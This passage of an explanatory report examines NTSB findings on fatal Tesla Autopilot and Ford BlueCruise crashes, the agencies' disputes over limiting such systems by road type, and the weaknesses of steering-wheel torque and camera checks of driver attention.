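Finding 5 is cautious, and the Board did not estimate how many crashes a road limit would prevent. The available evidence suggests that it would prevent only some. NHTSA reviewed Tesla crashes that had set off the airbags during or just after Autopilot use. A little over half were highway incidents, such as another vehicle cutting in. Others happened in places unsuited to the system, including city traffic, construction zones and intersections. A limit by road type could have prevented Autopilot use in many of those places, but it would have done little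 to prevent the highway crashes.

### Whether the choice of road belongs to the driver

In 2017, NHTSA held that the driver decides whether the road and other conditions suit the system. It defended this view more fully in a letter to the Board on 22 June 2020, writing that driver assistance systems "inherently rely on a fully attentive driver" to manage such conditions, and that this distinguishes them from higher levels of automation (NHTSA, 2020).

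This has some merit, because an attentive driver can see fog, roadworks or a waiting truck that a map may not show. Ordinary cruise control works on any road, and drivers are expected to use it sensibly. With Autosteer on, a driver watching the road on US-27A would have had time to brake for the truck, whether or not the system was designed for that road.

But the argument only works while the driver is paying attention, and a road limit is meant for when the driver is not. In a 2017 report, NHTSA accepted that long distractions were foreseeable and wrote that manufacturers have a responsibility "to design with the inattentive driver in mind". It also listed restricting availability or performance on roads outside the intended environment as a factor that designers of Level 2 systems should consider. So the agency already regarded a road limit as compatible with a duty to pay attention.

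Limiting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for would prevent careful drivers from using it on other roads where it might help them. The Board did not weigh this drawback. But the case for a limit is strongest on roads like the one near Williston, which had a known type of hazard that the car could not reliably detect.

### Delray Beach

Less than three years after Brown's death, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the crash, which happened on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A truck came out of a private driveway, slowed for a stop sign without fully stopping, and crossed the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 hit the side of the trailer at 69 mph. The Tesla's 50-year-old driver did not brake or steer away. The trailer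 sheared off the car's roof, and the car coasted about 1,680 feet before it stopped.

The Board gave almost the same probable cause as at Williston but was blunter about the contributing causes. Besides Autopilot's operational design, it named Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits. The Board had recommended these steps in H-17-41 and H-17-38, so it was now treating inaction on its own recommendations as a contributing cause of a death.

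The second crash also makes it less likely that Williston was a freak event. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate, but they involved the same type of road and the same crossing movement, and neither driver reacted.

### Tesla's failure to reply

On 28 September 2017, the Board sent Tesla recommendation H-17-41, which asked it to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. A software update a year earlier had made the timing of Autopilot's hands-off-the-wheel warnings depend on road type, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

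In February 2020, at its meeting on the Mountain View crash, the Board changed Tesla's status on H-17-41 from "Open—Await Response" to "Open—Unacceptable Response", according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. The Board also repeated H-17-38 to NHTSA.

Jennifer Homendy, by then the Board's chair, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on 25 October 2021 that Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not officially responded. The other five had described the steps they were taking, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021).

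Homendy also objected that Tesla had begun to let customers test "Full Self-Driving", a more capable driver-assistance package, on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes that the Board had investigated (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). Tesla did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. The company said that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were driver-assistance systems and that drivers must be ready to intervene at any time.

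### NHTSA's refusals

NHTSA declined to do what H-17-38 asked. In February 2018 it told the Board that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would use its powers over defects if it found a problem. It asked the Board to classify the recommendation as "Closed—Acceptable Response".

In its letter of June 2020, NHTSA called the goal complex, resource-intensive, "potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on sale. It gave several reasons:

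- An operational design domain has many dimensions, including weather, light and traffic as well as road type.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers can alter them through software updates after sale.
- Federal safety standards must by law be objective and practicable, and NHTSA doubted that any standard could meet that test and cover every system.
- If a system works only on mapped roads, testers cannot safely examine its other limits on a test track.

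These are serious objections to a single test for every condition, but weaker ones to a check on road type alone, which would have addressed the problem at Williston. The Board had also asked for a method of verification, which need not be a federal standard. As for the test track, Tesla had given NHTSA modified software to get around a similar difficulty in 2016, although the agency's objection concerned the versions that customers use.

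NHTSA asked the Board to classify H-17-38 as "Closed—Reconsidered". In comments on a proposed federal framework for automated driving, the Board again called for better oversight of systems that can operate outside their design domain (NTSB, 2021).

The NTSB's web page on its automated-vehicle investigations, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, lists H-17-43, the request to the trade associations, as closed on 15 September 2024. It gives no closing date for H-17-38 or H-17-41.

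### Tesla's current systems

Tesla has since widened the range of roads on which its cars can drive themselves under supervision. It stopped including Autosteer on new cars in January 2026. By September 2026, new customers could get automated steering only by subscribing to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is still a Level 2 system but works on nearly all roads, including city streets.

In H-17-41, the Board asked manufacturers to limit each system to the conditions they designed it for. That limit would exclude few roads for a system intended for nearly all of them. Such a system's safety at an intersection depends instead on how well it detects crossing traffic and how closely the driver supervises it.

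In 2024 NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after four reported crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the drivers in these crashes may not have known they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. The agency had relied on drivers to make that choice when it rejected recommendation H-17-38.

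## Why steering-wheel checks did not keep the driver attentive

A Level 2 system is safe only while the driver supervises it, so its designers need a way to tell whether the driver is doing so. In Brown's car, Tesla used a sensor that measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands was enough to register. The software used this contact as a proxy for whether the driver was watching the road and the system.

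### How version 7.1 checked on the driver

Brown's car ran version 7.1 of the Autopilot firmware. After too long without torque on the wheel, it issued warnings in a fixed order:

1. The instrument panel displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel".
2. A chime sounded.
3. A second, louder chime sounded.
4. The panel displayed a final message telling the driver to put hands on the wheel to maintain the set speed.
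5. The car slowed to a stop in its lane and switched on its hazard flashers.

Touching the wheel ended the warning sequence and restarted the timer, and version 7.1 did not limit how often a driver could do this. The NTSB thought only an incapacitated or completely unresponsive driver was likely to reach the last step.

Above 45 mph, the first warning came after 1 to 5 minutes without hands on the wheel. The wait was longer when the car was following another vehicle than when it detected nothing ahead. At 45 mph or below, the car gave no warning unless it took a curve fast enough to exceed a limit on sideways acceleration. The type of road did not affect the timing.

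### The record of the final trip

Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "at all times". During Brown's 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands for 25 seconds:

- 37 minutes × 60 = 2,220 seconds
- 25 ÷ 2,220 ≈ 1.1 percent

The seven warnings took up about two minutes of the trip in total, and none went past the first chime.

The longest stretch between alerts without any detected contact was nearly six minutes. This exceeded the five-minute maximum for driving above 45 mph, and the Board did not explain why. Some driving at or below 45 mph, where the timer rarely applied, could explain the difference.

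Brown did everything the car required of him. He gave it no input in the last 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, but version 7.1 could allow a gap that long before giving a first warning.

### Touching is not looking

In Finding 6, the Board concluded that steering-wheel torque is a "poor surrogate" for attention, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. This applied to more than Tesla, since the Board listed Level 2 models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that also measured torque.

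In Finding 9, the Board concluded that the way Autopilot monitored and responded to Brown's contact with the wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". It based this conclusion on his long periods without hands on the wheel and his failure to react to the truck.

Finding 6 is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on the facts of one crash. But the hands-on record also supports Finding 9, because it shows that the check didn't enforce even the behavior it measured. Tesla had told drivers to hold the wheel continuously, yet its software let Autopilot keep running with contact detected only about 1 percent of the time.

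### Research on supervising machines

The NTSB also argued that people are bad at the driver's job under Level 2 automation because it requires "passive vigilance", which means watching for a rare event with little else to do. The Board cited four works of psychology and engineering published between 1993 and 2010.

In the earliest study, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers carried out several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Autopilot posed a similar problem for Brown. It had steered without trouble for most of the trip, so he had little reason to expect a failure at any given moment.

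In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that such complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, whom the Board also cited, were more skeptical of the term, arguing that a person who seldom checks a reliable system may be dividing attention sensibly and will still miss some failures. The consequence for a car designer is much the same, because a reliable but imperfect system will sometimes fail while the driver is looking elsewhere.

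Much of this evidence came from laboratories and aviation. In 2017 Virginia Tech and Volvo were still running long-term studies of drivers using partial automation on real roads, and the Board called such studies essential. Later road research has mostly supported the Board's view of driver attention. The NTSB's 2026 report on the Ford crashes cited several studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems did more unrelated tasks, or looked away from the road for longer, than when driving manually.

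### Shorter intervals

The Board said that how long a driver may go without a warning is a vital part of any monitoring system. For comparison, it cited a new United Nations Economic Commission for Europe rule that it expected to take effect in early 2018. The rule would require a lane-keeping system to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch itself off in a controlled way after one minute.

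Tesla had also changed its timing by then. On 23 September 2016 it sent version 8 of the firmware to its whole fleet. The NTSB described this update twice, in the main text of its report and in Appendix C, and the two accounts do not match:

| | First warning above 45 mph | If the driver does not respond | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7.1 | 1 to 5 minutes | Two chimes, a final message, then a stop in the lane | No penalty |
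| Version 8, main text | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | Not described | Autosteer off for an hour or until the driver restarts the car |
| Version 8, Appendix C | 3 minutes | Chime after 15 seconds, then a louder one; the car slows 5 seconds later and Autopilot stays off until a restart | Autopilot off for the rest of the trip |
| European rule | 15 seconds | System off after 1 minute | Not described |

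The version 8 figures apply to the roads Tesla preferred, those with a center divider or limited access. On these roads, a driver traveling at 8 to 45 mph could go 10 minutes before the first warning, according to the main text.

On a long trip, a driver who lost Autosteer would get it back after an hour according to the main text, but only after the trip ended according to the appendix. Either way, the penalty fixed the largest weakness in version 7.1, which had let drivers reset the warnings indefinitely. Brown received seven warnings, and he would have lost Autosteer after the third if each had counted toward the limit, as both accounts suggest.

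The shorter timer alone might not have helped him. If his hands left the wheel when he last adjusted the cruise speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, version 8 would not have warned him before he hit the truck, because it waited at least two minutes when nothing was ahead of the car. In the same case, the European rule would have required a warning 96 seconds before impact and, if he ignored it, would have required the car to switch off automatic steering 51 seconds before impact.

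If the car had prompted the driver to touch the wheel four times a minute, he probably would have done so, given how he had answered the earlier prompts. Such frequent prompts help by leaving a driver less freedom to do something else. But each touch would still have shown only where his hands were, not whether he was watching the road.

### Recommendation H-17-42 and Mountain View

In recommendation H-17-42, the Board asked the six manufacturers of Level 2 cars to develop better ways to sense how engaged drivers are and alert those who are not engaged enough. It did not prescribe a technology, although cameras were already an option. Toyota had put an eye-tracking system in its Lexus cars, and the 2018 Cadillac CT6 used a small infrared camera on the steering column to follow the driver's head.

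Six months after the Board made the recommendation, another driver died while using Autopilot. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes the crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 when Autopilot steered it into the paved area between the main lanes and a left exit. It hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The 38-year-old driver did not respond, and the Board thought a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

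In its probable cause statement for the 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, the Board named "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing cause and said it had facilitated the driver's complacency. In the Williston report, the Board had criticized Autopilot's "operational design" as a whole. The game on the Mountain View driver's phone is also more direct evidence of distraction than anything investigators found in Brown's car.

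The Board repeated H-17-42 in its 2020 report on the crash. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk (H-20-2), to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International (H-20-3), and then to require monitoring that met those standards in every new Level 2 car (H-20-4). Before that report, the Board had left the method of monitoring to each manufacturer.

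NHTSA (2020) replied in June that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted "at this time". It said it would continue its research on monitoring and consider what to do once that work was complete.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023, nearly all those with Autopilot on US roads. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update. The update made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were attentive.

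NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part, and it concluded that Autopilot monitored drivers too weakly for a system that allowed them so much freedom. The Board had taken a similar position in 2017, when NHTSA thought Tesla's safeguards appeared adequate.

At the same time, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued in updated cars, and the agency's preliminary tests of those cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy was also optional, and drivers who accepted it could easily reverse it.

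As of March 2026, the NTSB rated the response to recommendation H-17-42 as "Open—Acceptable Response" for five manufacturers and "Open—Unacceptable Response" for one. It did not name that manufacturer, but it is probably Tesla, the only company that had not replied to the NTSB by October 2021. Tesla has made some changes of its own, and in 2021 it began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in some of its cars.

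### Two Ford crashes with camera monitoring

Ford's BlueCruise is a good test of the Board's remedies because it has versions of both safeguards that Autopilot lacked at Williston. Its hands-free mode works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Ford did not make Level 2 cars in 2017, so the Board had not sent it recommendation H-17-42.

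Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed within eight days in 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, one struck a Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, the other struck a stopped car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into another car, killing the drivers of both. Neither Ford driver braked or steered away, and neither Ford braked automatically.

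BlueCruise defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five seconds without a break. It then issued a warning, and if the driver remained inattentive, it issued stronger warnings and then braked. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so in principle a driver could look ahead for 0.2 seconds in every 5.2, or about 4 percent of the time, and never receive a warning.

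The San Antonio driver, who was following directions to a charging station, came close to this pattern. In the last five seconds he looked at the center screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. His glances at the road total one second, although an earlier passage of the NTSB report gives the total as no more than 0.4 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

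The San Antonio driver had received two warnings for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The Board calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is well over the threshold used by Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, which expects a system to detect a total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30 and to reset only after a two-second look at the road. It is unknown whether a warning would have made him see the Honda in time.

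The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. The camera system recorded the driver as looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. The system classified his gaze as on the windshield both times.

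The test is stronger evidence of the flaw than the crash is. Alcohol had impaired the driver in Philadelphia, cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and she was driving about 27 mph over the limit. She might not have responded even without a phone, and Ford had not designed the camera system to detect impairment.

Ford responded to the findings in a CNN story by Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, saying that it "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations. It also pointed out that the Board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That does not answer the criticism that the monitoring system, working as Ford designed it, had accepted a distracted driver as attentive.

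### What the Board now asks for

The NTSB still considers Ford's combination of camera and torque sensing an improvement on torque sensing alone, since a camera at least measures where the driver is looking. In 2026 the Board criticized how little Ford's software required drivers to watch the road, a weakness similar to how little Tesla's had required them to touch the wheel.

In Recommendation H-26-4, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 passenger cars. The systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and time their alerts to minimize the time drivers spend with their eyes off the road. In H-26-5, the NTSB asks Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

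H-26-4 replaces H-20-3 and H-20-4, which the Board closed as "Acceptable Action/Superseded" because NHTSA was still doing research. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that SAE International showed little interest in working on a standard, but that NHTSA had the expertise to write one alone. The European Union has moved faster, requiring distraction warning systems that monitor the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

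Better sensing may not be enough, because drivers adapt to whatever a car checks. Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which drivers learned the order of the warnings and found periods when they could do other things. Brown's record is consistent with this behavior, though nobody can tell from it whether he timed his touches deliberately.

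For this reason the Board also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on systems designed to keep drivers involved (H-26-1). One method is to let the driver share the steering. The car then holds the center of the lane less precisely, and the driver notices this and relies on the system less. This method works only in systems that require hands on the wheel.
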